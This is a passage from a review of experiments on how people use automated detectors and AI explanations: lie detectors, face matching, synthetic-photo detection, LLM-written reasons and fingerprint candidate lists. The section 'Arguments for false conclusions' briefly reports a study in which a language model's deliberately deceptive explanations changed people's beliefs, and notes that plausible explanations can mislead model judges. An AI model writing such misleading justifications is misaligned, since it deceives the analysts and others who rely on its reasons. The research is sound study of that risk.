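The 89% detector had an AUC of 0.90, and the people who saw its verdicts had an AUC of 0.76. The 54% detector had an AUC of 0.54 and its users 0.57, a difference that could easily be chance. Halving every score and adding six points would not have changed the ranking, so it would not have changed the AUC. People who used the better detector must therefore also have changed the ranking, usually for the worse. Some of the drop in AUC may come from pooling ratings from people who use a slider differently.

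Still, 0.76 is far above 0.57, which suggests that people relied a good deal on the better detector. How much it helped them is unclear, because no group judged the accounts without a detector.

### When people overruled the detector

An earlier experiment did include such a group. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, collected 1,640 statements about people's plans for the coming week, some of them invented. They trained software to classify statements by the kinds of words they contained, and it correctly classified about 69% of the statements not used in training. They then asked 586 people to rate 325 of these on a slider from truthful to deceptive.

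One group saw no verdict. In a second group, the slider started at the detector's score and people could move it anywhere. A third group could move it only ten points either way. The instructions described the detector as an AI program but gave no figure for its accuracy.

The researchers had a reasonable hope for the human contribution. Someone who claims to be planning a trip to London and says they will take the tube from Stansted Airport is probably making it up, because the tube doesn't go there. A person might know that, while software that counts kinds of words would miss it. The results did not bear this out:

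| Who decided | Accuracy | Lies caught | True statements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| People who saw no verdict | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| People free to overrule the detector | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People limited to ten points | 67% | 60% | 74% |

People who could freely overrule the detector did almost exactly as well as people who never saw its verdict. Kleinberg and Verschuere averaged the ratings for each statement, and their counts imply that these averages agreed with 47% of the detector's right verdicts and 46% of its wrong ones. People agreed with the detector no more often than if they had not seen its score, which is much stronger evidence that they rejected its verdicts than a gap in slider ratings would be.

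Kleinberg and Verschuere attribute the loss to truth bias, the tendency to assume that other people are honest. Truth bias would explain why the share of lies caught fell so far. But if people had shifted every score towards "truthful" by the same amount, the detector's AUC would have stayed at 0.75. It fell to 0.49 because they also changed the order in which the scores ranked the statements. They moved lies towards "truthful" almost twice as far as they moved true statements, perhaps partly because lies tended to start nearer the deceptive end and had more room to move.

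People also did not help when the detector was unsure. On 180 statements with scores close to the middle, the detector was right 62% of the time, while people who were free to overrule it were right 55% of the time. Some content moderation systems send only their uncertain cases to a person, which would have lowered accuracy here.

The ten-point limit preserved most of the detector's accuracy by stopping people from changing its output much. It would be a poor safeguard in casework, because it would also restrict an analyst who had proof that the detector was wrong.

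### Asking for a verdict, and knowing how good it is

In both of these experiments, participants with access to a detector saw its verdict whether they wanted it or not. Von Schenk and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, let some participants choose whether to see the verdict. Their detector correctly classified 67% of statements about weekend plans, but they did not tell participants this figure. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, report that only a minority asked for the verdict, but those who did almost always followed it. According to Loconte and colleagues, people were reluctant to accuse anyone without the detector's support. Those who asked for a verdict were also more likely to follow a verdict of "lie" than people who received one automatically.

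Asking may not be what makes people defer, since those who ask may already suspect the writer or have more faith in algorithms. The result is still a concern for laboratories that make a detector optional, as at Swofford and Champod's Level 1, because the analysts who choose to run it may be those most inclined to believe it.

Bhattacharya and colleagues found that people deferred to a bad detector in a lie-detection experiment. Participants read transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. They guessed which contestant was telling the truth, then saw an AI's pick and could keep their answer or switch. The AI's picks came from the language model GPT-4, which was right on 56% of 132 transcripts, compared with 33% for random guessing. The researchers chose transcripts so that the AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the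 time.

Participants who did not know that their AI adviser was right only 20% of the time did worse than they had on their own. When the researchers disclosed the figure, participants relied on the adviser less and no longer did worse. An adviser that was right 60% of the time improved their answers whether or not they knew how accurate it was. The researchers also asked participants how well they expected the AI to do, and attribute the harmful reliance entirely to expectations that were too high.

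As in the experiment on guilt by Agudo and colleagues, making an independent judgement first did not protect the final one. Comparisons between the three advisers are less reliable than the effect of disclosure, because each adviser was paired with a different set of five transcripts. Participants did worse than chance on the transcripts that GPT-4 mostly got wrong, even before they saw its advice.

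### Labels and scores beside faces

In face matching, people decide whether two photographs show the same person. Fysh and Bindemann ran an early experiment in which a fictitious algorithm labelled pairs of faces correctly on 60% of trials, incorrectly on 20%, and as "unresolved" on the rest. According to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people were more accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong, even though they were told to ignore the labels. If people had been weighing up whether to use each label, they should have found it easy to follow that instruction. The labels seem to have affected how the faces looked to them, or at least how sure they felt.

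Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some first saw an identity decision attributed to either a computer or another person, and others judged without one. People rated faces as more similar after a "same person" decision, and the size of the effect did not depend on whether the decision was said to come from a computer or a person. Any earlier opinion, not just a computer's, might therefore have this effect. If so, a laboratory that hides a colleague's conclusion from the next analyst has the same reason to hide the detector's.

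The effect grows when the task gets harder. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, compared faces with and without masks and found that people relied more on the algorithm when masks made matching harder. Time pressure also increased reliance, according to the title of the time-pressure paper.

A police facial recognition search presents several faces at once, often with a score for each. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, simulated such a search with 149 online participants, who compared a surveillance image of a robber with three candidates. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. The right answer was always "none of them".

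Participants rated the faces with higher scores as more similar. On a scale of 1 to 7, the average similarity rating was 4.2 for the candidate with a score of 98, 3.6 for the one with 90 and 3.2 for the one with 84. But the scores did not change whom people accused. Of the 110 participants who picked someone, about a third chose each candidate. The candidate with 98 was also always first on the page, so position alone might account for the difference in similarity ratings. Real candidate lists would also combine the two effects, because the top candidate usually has the highest score.

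In a second task, the same participants saw biographical details instead of scores, again assigned at random. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the robbery took place, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51% chose the man with the convictions, 26% chose the man who had been in prison, despite his perfect alibi, and 23% chose the Coast Guard veteran. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed the word "incarcerated" and missed the dates.

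The experiment can't establish their suggestion that a story about a person may be more persuasive than a number, though it fits the theory that jurors reason through stories. The faces were all white in the score task and all black in the biography task, and most participants were white. People find faces of another race harder to tell apart, and harder judgements are more open to influence. Attention was also poor, with only 21 of the 149 participants making fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check of what they had read about the candidates. The robber never appeared among the candidates, so the experiment couldn't test whether an accurate score would have helped people find him.

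*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reviews a few experiments in which people judged face pairs with a system's help. The partnership fell well short of ideal, and people's accuracy rose and fell with the system's. Working analysts might do better, but that needs to be tested in experiments with them.

### Fake videos and fake photographs

*Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026) reports that Groh and colleagues (2022) showed that combining human and model predictions could improve deepfake detection, but that a misleading prediction could also push people into a wrong answer. *Collab* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that journalists sometimes rely too much on imperfect detection tools at the expense of their own verification.

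What people might add to a detector depends on the mistakes they make without one. Soprano and colleagues collected ten judgements on each of 96 videos from online workers who had no detector. The workers rarely called a genuine video fake, but they missed many fakes. Taking the majority view made the answers more consistent, but it could not recover fakes that most workers had missed.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) compares people with AI models more directly, using the kind of photographs people submit in insurance claims and consumer disputes. The researchers gathered 200 real photographs of things like dented cars, spoiled food and receipts, and had six image generators each produce a synthetic version of every photograph, 1,200 in all. They showed 136 lay people 20 images each, half of them real, and gave all 1,400 images to four general-purpose AI models.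 People and models could answer "real", "synthetic" or "unsure".

People were right 65% of the time when they gave a definite answer. They called 36% of the real photographs synthetic and 35% of the synthetic ones real. They did no better than chance on images from the two hardest generators. The four models never called a real photograph synthetic, but on average they caught only 44% of the synthetic images and 6% of those from the hardest generator. Three specialised detectors did worse, and the best of them caught 9%.

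When real and synthetic images are given equal weight, the models' accuracy is 72% and people's is 65%. The models' overall accuracy is lower than people's, averaging 52%, but the overall figures aren't comparable. Six-sevenths of the images the models judged were synthetic, which lowers the score of any model that tends to answer "real".

An analyst using these models ought to check "real" verdicts first, because they are much less reliable than "synthetic" ones. On this test, every "synthetic" verdict was right. The models labeled all of the real images "real", but also an average of 56% of the synthetic ones. If half the images were synthetic, a "real" verdict would therefore be right only about 64% of the time. If that synthetic half came entirely from the generator whose images were hardest to detect, the figure would be about 52%.

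People and models also differed in when they answered "unsure". People did so on 146 of 2,720 trials (about 5%), and 94 of those trials showed real photographs. Three of the models never did. The fourth, GPT-5.1, answered "unsure" on nine of 1,400 images, and all nine were synthetic. Tan and colleagues read the human pattern as a tendency to avoid rejecting real evidence when in doubt. That seems generous, since people also rejected more than a third of the real photographs outright. The number of "unsure" answers on real photographs also can't show how people would have judged those photographs if forced to choose.

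People's confidence was more informative than the models'. When people rated their confidence at 2 out of 7, they were right about 30% of the time, and at 7 they were right 82% of the time. The models nearly always reported 6 or 7, and their accuracy fell as their confidence rose. GPT-5.1 was right on 65% of images at confidence 5 and 29% at confidence 7. Much of this decline must reflect the unusual mix of images, because six in seven were synthetic and a model that confidently answers "real" will usually be wrong. The scores are still a poor guide to which verdicts to check, because almost all of them were near the top of the scale.

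### Different mistakes, and who would spot them

If people and detectors make different mistakes, each could catch the other's. In Tan and colleagues' data, the four models tended to succeed and fail on the same images, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.84, where 1 would mean complete overlap. The correlation between people and each model was only 0.26 to 0.34. All four models missed the same 39% of the synthetic images. That figure would have been about 10% if their errors had been independent, so consulting three more models adds much less than it might appear to.

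One synthetic photograph showed burnt toast beside freshly diced tomatoes. All four models classified it as real with high confidence, but one participant judged it fake, reasoning that nobody would serve burnt food with good tomatoes. Kleinberg and Verschuere had hoped people would use this sort of everyday knowledge to detect lies. The best model did better than people on receipts. It classified 90% of them correctly, counting both real and synthetic ones, while people judged 51% of the real ones fake, often because of creases and warping that are normal in thermal paper.

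Of all the images compared, people were right and most models wrong on 19%, models were right and most people wrong on 10%, and both were wrong on 15%. Someone who always knew which side to believe could therefore reach about 85% accuracy. Nobody can do that, and the participants didn't see a model's verdict before answering, so the experiment shows how much people and models could gain by working together, not whether they would. If a person adopts the model's confident "real" verdict on the burnt toast, for example, the pair loses the benefit of what that person knows.

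A review of many experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), cited by Loconte and colleagues, found that combining people with AI tended to improve results on tasks where people were better than the AI and to worsen them where the AI was better. This gives some reason for pessimism about detecting lies in text, where the AI is better and unaided people perform at about chance. Photographs may be more promising because people make different errors from the models, and people's confidence gives some clue to when they are right.

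### Why people seem to defer on faces and resist on lies

Part of the contrast comes from the studies using different measures. Howard and colleagues measured whether a verdict moved people's ratings, and found that it did. Loconte and colleagues measured how far people's ratings were from the detector's, and found a gap. But the verdicts in their lie experiment also moved ratings, and someone who moves halfway towards a detector looks deferential by the first measure and resistant by the second. The clearest case of rejection is Kleinberg and Verschuere's study, where seeing the score made no difference to how often people agreed with it. Stewart and Kukucka's result also complicates a simple division between faces and lies, because the scores did not change people's choice of suspect.

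To explain the rest of the contrast, Loconte and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to call someone a liar because a false accusation has social consequences, but they did not test this. Their participants had no money at stake and were not told what would happen to the writer. The face experiments also count against it as a full explanation, since identifying a robber is a more serious accusation than doubting an insurance claim, and 74% of Stewart and Kukucka's participants named an innocent man in the task with scores. A related idea is that people presume others are honest until they have a good reason not to. This fits the game-show experiment, where people did follow a bad adviser, because they knew that two of the three contestants were lying and so could not presume that everyone was honest. But nobody has varied that presumption while keeping the rest of the task the same.

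People who thought they were better than the detector at spotting lies gave ratings further from its scores (a correlation of 0.34). Belief in their own skill may have led them to depart from the scores, but Loconte and colleagues asked about it after the task, so people who had just disagreed with the detector may have concluded that they were good at spotting lies. A better test would be to tell a random half of participants how badly people usually do, and the researchers propose something similar.

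Barragan and colleagues made face matching harder directly, by adding masks, and reliance increased. But difficulty can't explain the contrast between tasks, because lie detection is so hard that people perform at chance, and they should therefore have relied heavily on the detector. Perhaps reliance depends on how hard a task feels. Loconte and colleagues' participants rated the difficulty of the study at only about 3.6 out of 10, which suggests that they didn't realise how badly they were doing. A masked face is obviously hard to recognise, while a false story about a car accident can seem easy to see through. Researchers could easily test this conjecture by asking people in both kinds of experiment how sure they are before they see a verdict.

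How a verdict is displayed could also matter. Face experiments often use a plain label such as "same person", while the lie experiments used a position on a scale, which may encourage people to adjust the verdict. There is little evidence for this. Kleinberg and Verschuere started the slider at the detector's score, which should have encouraged people to stay near it, but people still moved away. The ten-point limit did change the outcome, but it changed what people could do, so the result is little evidence of how they read a score. To settle this, researchers would have to show the same verdicts on the same items as a label to some people and as a number to others.

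Disclosing a detector's overall accuracy has better support. Bhattacharya and colleagues told some people the detector's accuracy and withheld it from others who had the same transcripts, and those who knew that their detector was poor relied on it less. Loconte and colleagues' participants stayed closer to the 89% detector than to the 54% one, but its verdicts were also more accurate, so the disclosed figure may not explain all of the difference. Kleinberg and Verschuere's participants were given no figure, which may be one reason they ignored a detector that was much better than they were. Even people who were told that their detector was right 89% of the time ranked lies and truths less accurately than the detector did.

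## Experiments that add feature explanations or written narratives

People who see only a verdict have little to examine except the item itself. Reasons give them more to examine, and experimenters can isolate the effect by showing two groups the same verdicts and giving only one group the reasons. The results depend on which of three outcomes they measure: whether participants felt informed (for example, whether they understood or trusted the detector), how often they followed its verdicts, or whether their final decisions were correct. These measures can give different results, since a fraud investigator might find a paragraph of reasons illuminating and accept an incorrect verdict because of it.

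Apart from some work on fake images, these experiments used tasks from outside forensics. Members of the public predicted incomes and school grades, judged answers to exam problems or checked claims in the news. Their accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate a fingerprint analyst would be. The effects of explanations on whether people follow advice and open the evidence are more likely to apply to analysts, because they too must choose between reading an argument and looking at the evidence.

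### Heat maps and other feature explanations

Early experiments with feature explanations were discouraging. *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2022) reports that Bansal and colleagues (2021) found no significant improvement from explanations, which made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Alufaisan and colleagues (2021) found that people's decisions were no more accurate when they saw a classifier's predictions with an explanation than when they saw the predictions alone. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that result and cites a meta-analysis with similar findings.

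Boyd and colleagues tested heat maps on a task close to forensic work. Online participants decided whether pictures of faces were authentic or synthetic, then outlined the parts of each image that led to their answer. In the main experiment, 1,260 people each judged 18 faces (six authentic and 12 synthetic) without help. They then judged 18 more with the detector's verdict, a heat map of the areas that most influenced its verdict, or both.

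Without help, people recognised 66% of the authentic faces and 52% of the synthetic ones. They mistook faces from two of the six image generators for real ones about three times in four. Seeing the detector's verdict improved accuracy, but the heat map alone did not. Practice probably doesn't explain the gain from the verdict, because the people who saw heat maps had practised just as much.

However, a heat map is hard to interpret without a verdict. A red patch over the left eye means that the eye influenced the detector, but not whether it made the detector lean towards real or fake. The display also cycled through maps from ten versions of the detector in ten seconds. The result is therefore better evidence that a heat map can't replace a verdict than that adding a heat map to a verdict doesn't help.

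Boyd and colleagues also compared two ways of training the detector, and people did better with help from detectors that had learned to concentrate on the parts of a face that people themselves notice. This makes sense if a cue is useful only to someone who can see it. *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* (2021) addresses the same problem by removing fine image detail that a detector can use but people can't perceive. In the paper's survey of 84 people, 82% thought the new heat maps were closer than the standard ones to their own idea of why an image was fake, 92% found the maps they preferred helpful, and 73% felt they had become better at recognising fakes. Every image in the survey was fake, though, so the answers can't establish whether anyone had become better at telling fakes from genuine images.

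Feature explanations have a poor record, but there are exceptions. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) describes a study in which heat maps helped factory inspectors find faulty circuit boards. The inspectors' accuracy, averaged over good and faulty boards, rose from 88.6% to 96.3%. An inspector can compare a highlighted connector with the same connector on a faultless board. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations work when they make an answer quick to verify. A face on a fake profile has no faultless original, so the person looking at the heat map has to decide without one whether a highlighted eye looks wrong.

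Developers now also want detectors to explain their verdicts in writing. Entrants to the *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026) must supply a verdict on each image and two explanations, one for technical users and a simpler one for everyone else. The organisers want the explanations to support "trust, verification, and informed action". Trust and verification may well conflict, since a reader who trusts an explanation has less reason to verify it.

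### Plain and persuasive narratives

Marusich and colleagues tested whether written reasons would help more than the feature explanations in earlier studies. They asked the language model GPT-4o to predict, from short profiles of real people, either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. It was right about three-quarters of the time on incomes and two-thirds on students.

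The 320 online participants saw the same profiles and made their own predictions. They formed eight groups of 40, one for each combination of the two tasks and four displays. The first display showed only GPT-4o's prediction, while the others added an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word to discourage skimming. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

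Accuracy did not differ reliably between the displays (p = 0.44, meaning chance alone would produce differences this large 44% of the time), but how often people followed the AI did (p = 0.03). The only clear difference was that people followed GPT-4o more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw none. The persuasive version had a similar but less certain effect, and the extremely persuasive version had a smaller one. The researchers had expected people to follow the AI more as the text became more persuasive. Perhaps a neutral explanation is enough to persuade people, and overselling makes them suspicious.

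People who saw only the prediction followed GPT-4o noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Narratives led people to follow its wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for right predictions. Marusich and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so another experiment should confirm it before anyone relies on it heavily.

Reliance could rise while accuracy stayed about the same if a narrative made people follow both the AI's right and wrong predictions more often. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and a narrative makes people follow its right predictions five percentage points more often. If they also followed its wrong predictions about 12 points more often, that would cancel the gain. A study could therefore find no difference in accuracy even though people caught noticeably fewer of the AI's errors.

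People also took longer to respond when they saw the extremely persuasive text, and their response times varied widely. Timing began only once the whole explanation was on the screen, so the delay did not come from waiting for it to appear. The extra time did not make people more accurate. About 31% of those who saw no explanation or a neutral one did better than the AI, compared with 23% of those who saw either persuasive version, but this difference could be due to chance.

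Two features of the experiment make it hard to say how analysts would behave. Participants got immediate feedback, so they could learn when GPT-4o's reasons were poor. An analyst may wait months to learn that a verdict was wrong, or never find out. But participants couldn't look for more evidence, whereas an analyst who found a narrative weak could order another test or ask a colleague.

### Commentary that makes people feel they understand

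Language models can also explain feature explanations. Truss and colleagues showed 128 online participants seven charts and heat maps on subjects such as credit risk, heart attacks and circuit boards. Everyone saw each display twice, once alone and once with commentary from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The commentary named the type of display, explained how to read it and interpreted the example accordingly.

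With the commentary, people's agreement that they understood how the model worked rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and their trust in its prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Reported understanding increased for all seven displays, most for the circuit-board heat map. People who seldom used explanation tools gained more than regular users. An earlier round with 63 people and commentary from GPT-4o had similar results.

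In a statistical analysis, nearly all of the increase in trust was associated with the increase in felt understanding. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the commentary may have helped people understand the charts, or that its logical tone may have created an illusion of understanding.

A third possibility is that accuracy figures in the commentary gave participants a reason to trust the system even if they still couldn't read the heat map. GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy, so its commentary on the circuit board included the factory inspectors' rise from 88.6% to 96.3%. Commentary on a forensic detector could have the same effect if it combined an account of the item with the product's test results.

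The experiment measured only how informed participants felt. They made no decisions about the cases, so it can't show whether they would have followed the predictions or whether they would have been right to do so. More trust in a prediction is an improvement only if the prediction is reliable. Truss and colleagues advise anyone designing explanations for high-stakes work to test whether users understand them, catch errors and rely on the system appropriately.

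People may understand a model's reasoning better without acting differently. Marusich and colleagues describe experiments by Martens and colleagues (2025), who turned feature explanations into stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the feature explanations alone about nine times out of ten. They also did much better on tests of how well they understood the model's reasoning, but this did not affect how often they agreed with the model. Similarly, an analyst could learn exactly why a detector flagged a payment and still be no better able to judge whether the payment was fraudulent.

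### Reasons on one side or both

If people can check an answer themselves, they may ignore the explanation, which makes its effect hard to measure. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tried to prevent this by using problems that participants could follow but mostly couldn't solve. They recruited high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

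One group of 25 saw only the answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. A second group also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering. A third saw a summary of the trace. A fourth saw an argument for the answer, which another model had written afterwards, and a fifth saw arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw besides the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap in percentage points | Rated the explanation helpful |
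|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 | not asked |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 | 57% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 | 64% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 | 72% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. One-sided arguments led people to accept slightly more wrong answers, but traces did not, and both led people to accept many more right answers. People shown a trace distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well as people shown two-sided arguments, and both groups judged correctly 60% of the time.

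The conclusion also fits poorly with the paper's own measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. That share was highest, at 47%, among people who saw no explanation, compared with 44% for the one-sided argument and 41% for the two-sided one.

Two-sided arguments did stand out on one measure, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, which fell from 54% to 47%. This measure matters most to a laboratory worried about missed errors. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference is about seven judgements and could easily be due to chance.

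The experiment by Le, Miller and colleagues gives the idea some support, since evidence for and against a hypothesis also made people's decisions more accurate there. Palod and colleagues' participants accepted more correct answers with two-sided arguments than with the answer alone, but fewer than with a trace or a one-sided argument. Two-sided arguments therefore look promising, but results from 25 people are not enough reason to expect a large effect.

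Miller's evaluative AI makes no recommendation and leaves the analyst to propose a hypothesis, while Palod and colleagues' version gives an answer first, followed by arguments about it. A fraud alert with a list of innocent explanations underneath would be closer to Palod and colleagues' design, and the word "fraud" at the top might still anchor the analyst's judgment.

People's knowledge of a problem also seems to have mattered. When they said they already knew the answer, they judged the AI correctly 80% of the time without any explanation. When they thought they could solve the problem given more time, they were right 47% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and 64% when they saw two-sided arguments. These groups are very small, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, the pattern suggests that experienced analysts may gain least from written reasons on routine items and most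 on items they could solve only with more time.

People's ratings were a poor guide to which explanation was best. Participants most often said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. They said this least often about the trace, the only text from the process that produced the answer.

When people called a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. They rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its answer. But muddled reasoning could also be a useful warning that an answer is wrong, in which case rewriting it as a fluent paragraph would remove the warning.

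### Arguments for false conclusions

Unlike the experiments above, the study by Danry and colleagues (2025) tested deliberately deceptive explanations from a language model. According to their paper's title, these changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest explanations did. Marusich and colleagues add that deceptive explanations can also be more persuasive than no explanation. The title of *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) indicates that plausible explanations can mislead models too.

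A laboratory's detector is not instructed to deceive, so its mistakes may have a weaker effect. But if it wrongly labels a recording fake and a language model then writes up the reasons, the result is still an argument for a false conclusion. The model can cite accurate details that fit the label, such as an unusual pause or a change in background noise, and leave out their ordinary causes.

Si and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about fact-checking in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. The exception is serious for forensic work. Analysts can easily catch a wrong verdict when the reasons given for it are obviously bad, so they need the most help when the reasons look good.

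### When the evidence is on the same screen

Giving people the underlying sources may reduce their reliance on wrong answers. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that it did, whereas explanations from a language model made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, as Palod and colleagues report. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. Kim and colleagues had chosen sources with correct information, so the benefit may have come more from seeing a credible source listed than from reading it. A detector that listed irrelevant or invented sources might look just as well supported to someone who never opened them.

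Warren and colleagues let participants read the source documents without following a link. Their experiment, also a chapter of Sun's thesis, bears most directly on whether explanations replace checking, because the researchers recorded what people opened. They showed 208 online participants eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with a language model's verdict of true or false, a percentage for its certainty, and two closed boxes that participants could click to read the documents behind the verdict. Participants then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research.

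One group saw only the verdict and the percentage. A second group read reasons for the verdict, and a third read reasons for the model's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the two documents. In one example, the model labeled as false, with only 31% certainty, the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. According to the verdict explanation, the claim distorted a quotation about badly sited windmills. The uncertainty explanation listed the phrases that had raised or lowered the percentage.

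| Outcome | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Right verdicts used | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Average helpfulness rating, out of 5 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

Both kinds of explanation seemed more helpful than none, and both led people to check less, opening fewer documents. There was no reliable difference in how often people used the verdicts, right or wrong, so over-reliance did not measurably increase. The small differences in the table could still be real, since about 70 people per group is too few to rule out an effect of a few percentage points.

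One reason may be that the explanations quoted or summarised the documents. Someone who read that a document contradicted the claim knew which box to open and what to look for. People in all three groups said they used the evidence in roughly two-thirds of their decisions, even though those with explanations opened less of it. Some participants reported spotting errors in the AI's logic from the explanation alone, and others noticed that the explanation did not match the documents. These explanations are closer to Fok and Weld's highlighted encyclopedia sentence than to GPT-4o's free-standing arguments about students and incomes.

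The researchers had expected the reasons for uncertainty to protect people best. These reasons may have helped a little, but some participants found them contradictory and confusing. The percentage seems to have been useful by itself, as people used 63% of high-certainty verdicts and 47% of low-certainty ones. Adding a paragraph to explain the percentage did not measurably improve on this.

People who trusted the system more tended to check the documents less, though the correlation was weak (−0.29). They also seem to have followed the AI more, with a correlation of 0.43 across all participants. But Warren and colleagues report negative correlations within each of the three groups, which is hard to reconcile with that figure, so the relationship between trust and reliance in this study remains unclear.

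Before the main experiment, Warren and colleagues ran a pilot in which they asked people whether each claim was true or false and set no time limit. People read the documents, worked out the answer and paid little attention to the AI. So in the main experiment, the researchers asked people to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, and set a five-minute limit. Short documents that are easy to open may therefore encourage independent judgement more than any explanation does, provided people have time to read them.

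The change also limits what the results can show about correct decisions. Someone who sends a correct verdict for more research loses time but does not make a false finding. Because the AI had used the same two documents, reading them tests how it interpreted its evidence, but not whether it had the right evidence. An analyst who opens the three payments cited in a fraud narrative can check whether the narrative describes them correctly, but may need the customer's other payments, or a phone call to the customer, to find an innocent explanation.

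The AI was also wrong unusually often in these experiments. Half its verdicts in Warren and colleagues' study and half its answers in Palod and colleagues' study were wrong, so participants who checked had a good chance of catching an error. A detector in daily use may be wrong far less often, so an analyst who opens every document will usually find the verdict was right. If people open fewer documents when given reasons, even by a detector that is wrong half the time, they may open fewer still when the detector is rarely wrong.

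## Experiments with working analysts

Working analysts could be less deferential to a detector than online volunteers, because they know the material, may have to defend their decisions, and have probably seen the software fail. But they also have other cases waiting, and little reason to slow down if the detector is usually right. Few experiments have tested which effect is stronger, because few analysts have time to take part. Those who do usually know they are being tested, so they may check more than they would at work.

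### Moving the true match down the list

One project avoided that problem by not telling the analysts they were in an experiment. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) describes three experiments that altered candidate lists in fingerprint examiners' normal work. *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) later reported the first experiment, whose 23 participants were all qualified to testify in court. They received the lists through the software they used for remote casework and believed the cases were real.

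The researchers chose 160 marks of medium or low quality and searched for each in a database of prints from about 3,000 people, which gave lists of 10 or 20 candidates. They prepared five versions of every list. They left the true match out of one version and put it first, second or third, eighth or fifteenth, or last in the other four. Different examiners received different versions for the same mark, and most received the one without a match, since most real searches find nothing. Examiners had to judge every candidate, even after finding a match. They made 55,200 comparisons, 1,832 of them with the true match.

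Examiners spent longer on the true match when it was listed first than when it was listed anywhere else. Because the researchers varied the position of the same print, similarity can't explain the difference. But position had no clear overall effect on whether examiners missed the match, meaning that they excluded it or called it inconclusive. They missed it 26% of the time when it was first, 28% when it was second or third, 31% when it was eighth or fifteenth, and 26% when it was last.

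In fast comparisons, examiners were more likely to miss a true match lower in the list than one at the top. Dror and Wertheim conclude that a low rank shortens the comparison and so causes missed matches. The experiment provides good evidence that a low rank shortens comparisons, because the researchers controlled the position. The evidence that shorter comparisons cause misses is weaker, because examiners chose their own pace and their quick comparisons may have differed from slow ones in other ways.

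The examiners also made 49 false identifications, mostly of prints ranked first or second. In 37 cases, the examiner had identified more than one print on the same list, which may mean they clicked the wrong button. The other 12 were also concentrated near the top. The examiners may have deferred to the ranking, or they may have been misled by how similar the top prints were, since the software ranks the most similar prints first and the first experiment didn't shuffle them. Dror and Wertheim reply that some examiners identified the wrong person even though the true match was further down. Similarity could still explain those errors, because an examiner who works down the list will see a convincing print from the wrong person before reaching the true match.

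The second experiment shuffled some of the lists, so that neither rank nor score reflected how similar a print was. The 31 false identifications were again concentrated near the top of the lists. However, the analysis pooled shuffled and unshuffled lists, so similarity could still explain part of the pattern. Examiners also missed more true matches in the shuffled lists, where the true match usually had a lower score.

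A third experiment, with new marks, changed both ranks and scores. The true match's position had no reliable effect on misses or on comparison time, although rank had affected comparison time in the previous large experiment. Examiners spent longer on prints with higher scores. Together, the three experiments suggest that qualified examiners respond to what the software displays, but they don't establish that the ranking causes examiners to miss many true matches.

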